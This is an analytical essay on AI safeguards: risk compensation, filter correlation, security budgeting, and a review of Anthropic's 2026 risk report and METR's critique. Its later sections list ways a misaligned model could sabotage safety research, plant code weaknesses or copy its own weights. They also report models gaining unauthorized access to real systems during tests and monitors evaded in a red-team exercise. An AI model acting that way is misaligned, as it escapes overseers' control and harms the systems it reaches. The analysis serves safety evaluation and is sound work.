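At enmity 0.3, making the full version safer nearly doubles the total risk at first. If both states use the restrained version, each expects to lose 22.4. A state that switches to the full version alone gets the first attempt, but if that version's risk is 22%, it expects to lose 23.4, so it doesn't switch. If the risk falls to 15%, it expects to lose only 16.4, so it switches. The other state reasons the same way, and once both have switched, each expects to lose 28.4, which is 6 more than before the improvement. The improvement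 lowers the total risk only if it brings the full version's risk below about 8.3%.

When enmity is 0.6, losing the race is so bad for a state that both already use the full version at a risk of 22%. Safety improvements cannot make them any less restrained, so each one reduces the total risk.

For this reason, Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it can reduce the risk substantially, but they don't conclude that safety research is generally harmful. Reducing enmity never raises total risk in their model, so it is a safer goal than a small technical improvement.

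The sudden switch depends on the model having only a few versions, and the draft is labeled preliminary. AI companies also differ from these states because they sell one model after another, and no single release ends the competition. Companies that already release the most capable models they can are closer to the states at enmity 0.6, so better safeguards should reduce the risk in their case. A small improvement in safeguards is most dangerous when it applies to something that companies still hold back.

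### An experiment with 338 players

The same model predicts that a state will sometimes take more risk when it is behind than it would if it caught up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a related question in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

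In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which the players shared if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

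| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe choices | Setback risk at that rate of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 6.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe somewhat more often. The players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

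Their other analyses were exploratory. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

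If we treat a lower maximum risk as a better safeguard, the players offset very little of its benefit by taking more risk. If the 10% group had chosen Unsafe as rarely as the 60% group, its setback risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%. The extra Unsafe choices therefore cancelled only about 3% of the reduction from the 60% group's 33%, far from the complete reversal that can occur in the race model.

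There are several reasons not to apply this figure to AI companies. The 10% group played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. A player could also beat an opponent who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. That carried a setback risk of only 10% even at the highest maximum, so the maximum had little effect on how much risk a player had to take to get ahead. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many other people. And no player adopted, paid for or evaluated a safeguard. The experiment tests how people in a race respond to a known risk, which is only part of what a developer does after buying a better filter.

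### Ceilings that turn safeguards into permission

A developer can take more risk in response to safeguards without any rival and without becoming careless, simply by following its own rules. Suppose that it may release a model only if the estimated residual harm is at most 2 units a year. If a model would do H units of harm without safeguards and the safeguards together miss a share m, the rule permits release when m·H ≤ 2. The most dangerous model it permits therefore has

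H = 2/m.

| Safeguards | Estimated miss rate | Harm without safeguards, for the most dangerous model permitted | Estimated residual harm | Actual residual harm if the filters' failure correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One filter | 10% | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Two filters | 1% | 200 | 2 | 11 |

Each filter lets the developer release a model ten times as dangerous while the estimated residual harm stays at 2. If the danger of new models doubles every six months, each filter allows about 20 more months of progress. The ceiling works like the target level of risk in Wilde's theory of drivers, except that the developer sets it deliberately.

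This may be what the developer and the public want. A more capable model may help to cure diseases, and if 2 units of harm is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI, there is no reason to forgo those benefits once safeguards keep harm to that level. The filters then lead to better models instead of less harm, so anyone who looked only at the remaining harm would wrongly conclude that they had achieved nothing.

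The rule becomes dangerous when the developer overrates its safeguards. Actual harm equals the ceiling multiplied by the ratio of the true miss rate to the estimated one. If the first filter misses 20% of harmful requests instead of 10%, the actual harm is 4 units, twice the ceiling. Under the rule, an overrated filter leads to more harm than if the developer had never used it, whereas without the rule it would only help less than expected.

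Correlated failures have the same effect. At a failure correlation of 0.5, the two filters let through 5.5% of the harm instead of 1%. Harm would have fallen from 2 units to 1.1 if the developer had added the second filter and kept the 20-unit model, but releasing the 200-unit model raises it to 11. The two filters are therefore in conflict because using both leads to more harm than using one, although neither interferes with the other's work. If the developer had attacked both filters together and measured the 5.5%, the rule would have permitted a model with a harm of about 36 units, not 200.

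If something disables all the safeguards at once, for instance if a thief copies the weights, the developer with two filters faces 200 units of harm, compared with 2 for the developer with no filters.

A ceiling on the risk of each release also doesn't limit the number of releases. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases together have a nearly 10% chance. A safeguard that makes approval easier could therefore raise the total risk even if every model meets the ceiling.

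### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He then reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

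The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

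The release pause is consistent with risk compensation, although it looks like the opposite. A developer that accepts risk up to a fixed ceiling would also hold back its next model while its filters were too weak, then release it once they improved. The pause shows that Anthropic's safeguards affect what it releases, which must be true for either compensation or caution. The important question is how much risk remains after the filters improve.

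The training delay is better evidence against full compensation. A developer that only wanted to stay at its risk ceiling would wait until it met its existing standard, but Anthropic says it raised the standard. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment, which should slow the growth of danger and speed up work on safeguards.

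However, the delay may do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

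That estimate covers only one purpose of the delay. The new model's weights can't be stolen until they exist, which will be at least six weeks later than planned, and Anthropic can use that time to improve the security that will protect them. So the delay could noticeably reduce the risk from this particular model even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models for 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept doing it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days.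 Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

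Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what kind of rule should slow development. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Lifland sees more promise in a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap doesn't depend on a company's safeguards, so overrating them can't loosen it. But it gives companies less reason to improve their safeguards and holds back research that would have been safe.

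The choice between a fixed cap and rules that reward safeguards depends partly on how well anyone can estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Lifland expects disputed judgments to be unavoidable with current risk assessment, and the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's risk report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. This favors a fixed cap for the most serious risks, where an error would be hard to reverse, and rewarding safeguards where developers can measure the remaining harm.

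### Restricted access in place of filters

A developer whose filters are too weak for a general release can instead limit who uses the model. If customers who pass a background check would cause only 1% of the harm from the 200-unit model in the earlier example, the developer can meet the 2-unit ceiling either by releasing the model to everyone behind two independent filters or by releasing it without filters to those customers alone. Restricted access and filters are perfect substitutes for the purpose of getting permission to release.

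The two approaches fail for different reasons, though. If the filters' failure correlation is 0.5, the general release causes 11 units of harm, while the restricted release still causes 2. Adding both filters to the restricted release would reduce its harm to 0.11 units, if they work as well on approved customers as on the public. Restricted access is therefore especially useful while a developer is unsure how well its filters work together, although it prevents most people from using the model.

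Anthropic's pause on general release uses restricted access as a temporary replacement for filters that aren't ready. Its tight restriction on biology questions to Fable 5 worked similarly, and Anthropic relaxed it after retraining the classifier. The better classifier led to wider access rather than a more dangerous model. This is still risk compensation, because keeping the tight restriction alongside the better classifier would have left less risk. But many biologists benefited from the change, and it may have reduced safety only slightly if the new classifier catches as much as the company says.

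The 14-day wait restricts Anthropic's own researchers instead of its customers. Limits on customers don't address risks inside the company. A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build a more capable successor, which needs better safeguards too. Pausing release without limiting internal use could therefore reduce misuse now while the next model becomes more dangerous.

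### Safeguards or rivals as the limit on speed

Better safeguards can lead a developer to take more risk only if weak safeguards were holding it back. If a company already trains and releases models as fast as it can, a new safeguard won't speed it up, and the full reduction in harm remains. Competition appears to set the pace for much of the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In tests that month, FAR.AI found that the safeguards of two leading models on the market could be broken for less than $300 each, so weak safeguards had not kept those models from release.

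Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other developers copy Anthropic's safety methods because job candidates and customers value them. When a particular safety practice persuades someone to join Anthropic, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This works best for a company in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even the best current safety practice is far from good enough.

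The race model suggests that the benefit of sharing a safety method depends on what rivals are doing. If they already release their most capable models, a published filter makes those releases safer. If they are holding back a dangerous capability because they can't control it, they may release it once they have a method that solves only part of the problem. Filters for ordinary chatbots mostly fit the first case. Methods for supervising AI systems that build their own successors may fit the second, since Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let AI do this without human involvement.

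The public evidence does not show how much of the benefit of better safeguards developers use to increase capability or widen access. Anthropic has both tightened its standards and restored access after improving a filter, but one company's decisions over a few months can't establish a general rate. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing its estimates of residual risk before and after adding a safeguard to a model, and again when it releases the next model. The first two estimates would show how much the safeguard reduced risk, and the third would show how much of that reduction the developer gave up in the next release.

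## Choosing a set of safeguards on a fixed budget

However much risk a developer accepts, it has limited money for safeguards, and its users will tolerate only so many false refusals. Suppose that misuse of a model would do 100 units of harm and that the developer has $5 million to spend. Its main filter, a guard model, costs $3 million and misses 10% of harmful requests. The other $2 million will pay for one more filter, and the developer has two candidates:

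- a twin of the main filter, which is cheap because it reuses the main filter's training data. It also misses 10%, and its failures correlate with the main filter's at 0.6.
- a set of written rules, which misses 30% independently of the main filter.

In separate tests, the twin looks three times as good as the rules. But the main filter and the twin together let through

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%

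of harmful requests, while the main filter and the rules let through 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The twin misses 64% of the requests that get past the main filter, and the rules miss only 30% of them. The twin would be the better purchase only if its failure correlation were below about 0.22. Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.56 among three leading models that acted as judges, so 0.6 is a realistic figure for similar systems.

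### How the best set changes

The rules are the better purchase only while harmful requests are the developer's sole concern. Each row of the table adds a complication.

| What the developer takes into account | Best use of $5 million | Harm that remains | Harm with the previous row's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | Main filter and rules | 3 | n/a |
| A 2% limit on false refusals | Main filter and looser rules | 5 | Over the limit |
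| 20 more units of harm from stolen weights | Stricter main filter and basic security | 18 | 25 |
| Attackers who can all use either route | Rules and better security | 48 | 60 |

**False refusals.** The main filter and the twin each refuse 1% of harmless requests, and the rules refuse 3%. If the developer will refuse at most 2% in total, it can add the twin to the main filter but not the rules, which would bring the total to 4%. If the developer can loosen the rules until they refuse only 1% of harmless requests and miss 50% of harmful ones, the rules are still the better choice. Together with the main filter, they let through 5% of harmful requests, compared with 6.4% for the main filter and the twin. If the rules can't be adjusted, the developer should buy the twin.

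The developer could also skip the second filter and let the main one use the whole 2%. If the main filter's miss rate then falls to 8%, this option does worse than either pair but saves $2 million. Developers should always include the single-filter option in the comparison. In Karne's tests, a single request monitor missed only slightly more harmful requests than the best pair when it was allowed as many false alarms.

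Thieves who copy the weights would do another 20 units of harm, which no filter can prevent. For $2 million, the developer can buy basic security that stops half of all thefts. This security doesn't require refusing any users, so the main filter can use the whole 2% allowance. That leaves 8 units of harm from requests and 10 from theft. Basic security leaves less total harm than the looser rules whenever theft would otherwise do more than 6 units.

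Traffic that bypasses a filter has the same effect as a second threat. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that contractors' exchanges with its models had gone unfiltered for eleven months. Contractors probably pose less risk than the public. But if 5% of harmful requests reach a model by an unfiltered route and filters miss 1% of the rest, about 6% get through overall. Filtering that route would then stop more harmful requests than any improvement to the existing filters.

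Suppose that all 120 units of harm come from attackers who can either send requests or steal the weights, and who pick whichever is more likely to work. With the strict main filter and basic security, 8% of requests and 50% of thefts succeed, so every attacker turns to theft and 60 units of harm remain. The developer would do better to replace the main filter with the rules, which miss 40% of harmful requests if they can use the whole 2% allowance. That leaves $3 million for better security, which stops 60% of thefts. Requests and thefts then each succeed 40% of the time, and 48 units of harm remain.

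Giving up the better filter is a serious mistake if most attackers can only send requests. With these numbers, it is worthwhile only if more than about three-quarters of the harm comes from attackers who can use either route. The developer therefore needs to know which routes its attackers can use, as well as how good its filters are.

A simple way to choose a set is to keep adding whichever safeguard averts the most additional harm for its price. For equally priced filters on a fixed stream of requests, this method averts at least 63% as much harm as the best set of the same size. It can fail completely when safeguards are complements. In the last row of the table, a developer who tested the filter and security one at a time would buy neither, because with only one in place, every attacker takes the other route and no harm is averted.

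### The Gordon and Loeb ceiling

So far the size of the budget has been given. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The firm loses λ if someone breaches its security. An attack comes with probability t and succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra. With L = tλ, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), so the firm picks z to maximize

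(v − S(z, v))·L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every additional dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the dollar before it, and that enough spending can bring the probability as close to zero as the firm likes. They then examine two families of functions. In one of them, S = v^(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. For a given v, this is the same as S = v·e^(−kz) with k = α·ln(1/v). At the best level of spending, the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of expected loss, so

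kvL·e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kvL)/k.

Let x = kvL, the expected loss that the first dollar averts. The best spending as a share of the expected loss is then ln(x)/x. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e (about 2.7). In the other family, the share also stays below 37%.

| Loss averted by the first dollar | Best spending, if the expected loss is $100 | Expected loss that remains |
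|---|---|---|
| $1 or less | $0 | $100 |
| $1.50 | $27 | $67 |
| $2.72 | $37 | $37 |
| $20 | $15 | $5 |

Spending is low both when protection is ineffective and when it is so effective that a little is enough. The 37% is therefore a maximum, and Gordon and Loeb stress that the best amount is usually far lower. They also found that firms should not always prioritize their most vulnerable information. In the family above, k approaches zero as v approaches 1, so a firm may do best to protect moderately vulnerable information and leave the most vulnerable unprotected.

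The 37% ceiling depends on conditions that often fail for AI. One is that returns diminish from the first dollar, which rules out strong complements. If burglars check both doors, one lock prevents none of the loss and two prevent 90% of it. With an expected loss of $100 and locks that cost $25 each, the owner should spend $50, well above the $37 that the ceiling allows.

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which treats a certain loss of $100 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equally bad, and they consider this assumption unrealistic when a loss would be ruinous. They also say the model is not meant for national or public assets. The model counts only the firm's own losses. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the world $20 trillion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, the ceiling on spending is $3.7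 billion based on the developer's expected loss and $74 billion based on the world's.

The model also doesn't account for correlated failures. It includes only one threat and assumes that enough spending can achieve any degree of safety. But if all of a developer's filters share a weakness, adding more filters can't reduce the probability of a breach below some minimum. To reduce the risk further, the developer needs a different kind of safeguard, and a formula for total spending doesn't help to choose one.

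### One strong layer or several cheap ones

The same budget can pay for one excellent safeguard or several mediocre ones. OscarD would prefer one very strong layer against a highly skilled opponent, and also gives reasons for this preference that apply to any opponent. Layers can share a point of failure, as when a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks all use one power supply. More layers make the system harder to reason about and can interfere with one another, which gives attackers more to exploit. Some layers are also a poor use of money. OscarD suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, masks, lockdowns and contact tracing may have been less cost-effective than faster testing and approval of vaccines.

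A commenter called zeshen replied that safety engineers want more than one barrier because even an excellent one can fail, and that this doesn't justify making any of them weaker. In zeshen's account, engineers don't treat defense in depth as a choice between many leaky layers and one good one. OscarD answered that limited resources force that choice anyway.

Each is right under different conditions. Suppose the money buys either one layer that misses 2% of attacks or two that each miss 10%.

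| Assumption | One strong layer lets through | Two cheap layers let through |
|---|---|---|
| The cheap layers fail independently | 2% | 1% |
| Their failure correlation is 0.25 | 2% | 3.25% |
| 5% of attackers can get past any cheap layer | 2% | 6.0% |
| Every layer has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it useless | 6.9% | 2.1% |

The third row is OscarD's case, and adding more cheap layers would never bring the figure below 5%. The last row supports zeshen, as long as the flaws are independent. If 5% of attackers are that skilled and hidden flaws are equally common, the two options are about equal, at 6.9% and 7.0%.

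The choice therefore depends partly on how well anyone can verify the strong layer. OscarD would like the case for a superhuman AI's safety to rest on one strong, easily checked argument instead of many fuzzy ones, but concedes that such strong arguments are rare and may contain unforeseen mistakes. For current AI systems, whose developers can't verify any safeguard that thoroughly, zeshen's position is safer. One of the layers should still be strong, because, as another commenter on the essay, Chris Leong, pointed out with the example of six children standing in front of a tank, stacking weak layers is not defense in depth.

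### The safeguards in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer combines safeguards against its own models. The misalignment section covers models that existed on July 15, 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It considers whether a model with wide access inside an organization might misuse that access and so make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including a model sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code to help later models, and copying its own weights to outside computers.

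Some safeguards block actions: security for the weights, sandboxes that confine what a model can access, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that stop dangerous actions. Others look for misbehavior after it has happened, mainly automated monitors that read records of what models did. Anthropic also relies on its training and on an alignment assessment that looks for bad behavior before wide use.

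To combine these, Anthropic splits the risk by type of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat low |
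| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Not rated separately | Low | Low |

Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low. A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that this is higher than its previous rating of "very low".

The ratings are less independent than the table suggests, because many of them rest on the same claim that the models are unlikely to be able to plan and carry out harm without Anthropic's monitors and tests detecting it. The absence of evidence for severe misalignment is reassuring if that claim is true, but if it is false, such misalignment is more likely to exist and the monitors are more likely to miss it.

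Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, severe misalignment has a 2% chance of existing and the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing. If it is false, the figures are 30% and 80%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of misalignment is 4.8% and the chance of failure is 17%, and multiplying them gives a risk of 0.8%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first:

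0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The risk is about three times as high because both protections fail for the same reason. Multiplying the two estimates is valid only if the estimate for the safeguards already assumes that the misalignment exists and has gone unnoticed. Anthropic partly allows for this, since it rates its safeguards as less reliable against severe misalignment that appears in most situations.

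For harm that staff could still reverse, Anthropic also relies on repetition. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where monitors can see them, a monitor would probably catch at least one, and staff would then step in. If monitors catch 18% of attempts and catch or miss each one independently, the chance that they catch at least one attempt in ten is

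1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

But if all ten attempts use the same trick, the monitors may catch either all of them or none, in which case the chance stays at 18%. It also stays at 18% if the model is skilled enough to succeed on its first attempt.

Several layers have already failed together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either working safeguards or a closed test environment might have prevented the harm.

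### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

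The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions after the company commented.

A model's limited ability is a safeguard that costs nothing and works against every pathway, including those nobody has thought of, but it disappears as the developer improves its models. It also makes other safeguards more effective. In a test that METR (2026) describes in its June progress report, a researcher playing a misbehaving model got around Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find this very hard because the monitors would also see their planning.

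A more capable model may therefore weaken several protections at once. The figures below are invented.

| | Model with limited abilities | More capable model | More capable model that also evades monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it attempts serious harm | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it is able to succeed | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 30% | 30% | 60% |
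| Overall risk | 0.12% | 4.8% | 9.6% |

To keep the more capable model's risk at 0.12%, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 30% to 0.75%. The fact that the first model did no harm is weak evidence that the safeguards are that good, because that model's own limits would have prevented nearly all the harm.

Anthropic's reports show this layer of safety, the models' limited abilities, weakening. The February 2026 report made a separate claim that Anthropic's models had limited ability to reason without writing their thoughts down and to complete long software tasks. None of the eight main claims in the August report is about limited ability at long software tasks. The August report lists several ways it could be wrong, including that covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that abilities may change suddenly in larger models.

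METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on another threat. It agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, publicly responded to METR's related findings on the pace of the company's research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) writes that the company broadly agrees that its models are probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a gap in ability that would once have lasted two years lasts about one, so Anthropic has half as long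 to build safeguards that don't depend on that gap.

Safeguards that depend less on a model's clumsiness should get priority in the next budget. A sandbox with no outside connection, for example, depends on it less than a monitor that waits for repeated attempts. A developer can also gain time by slowing its own progress, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed training its next model, though it is not bound to do so again. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, even if rivals continue. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.
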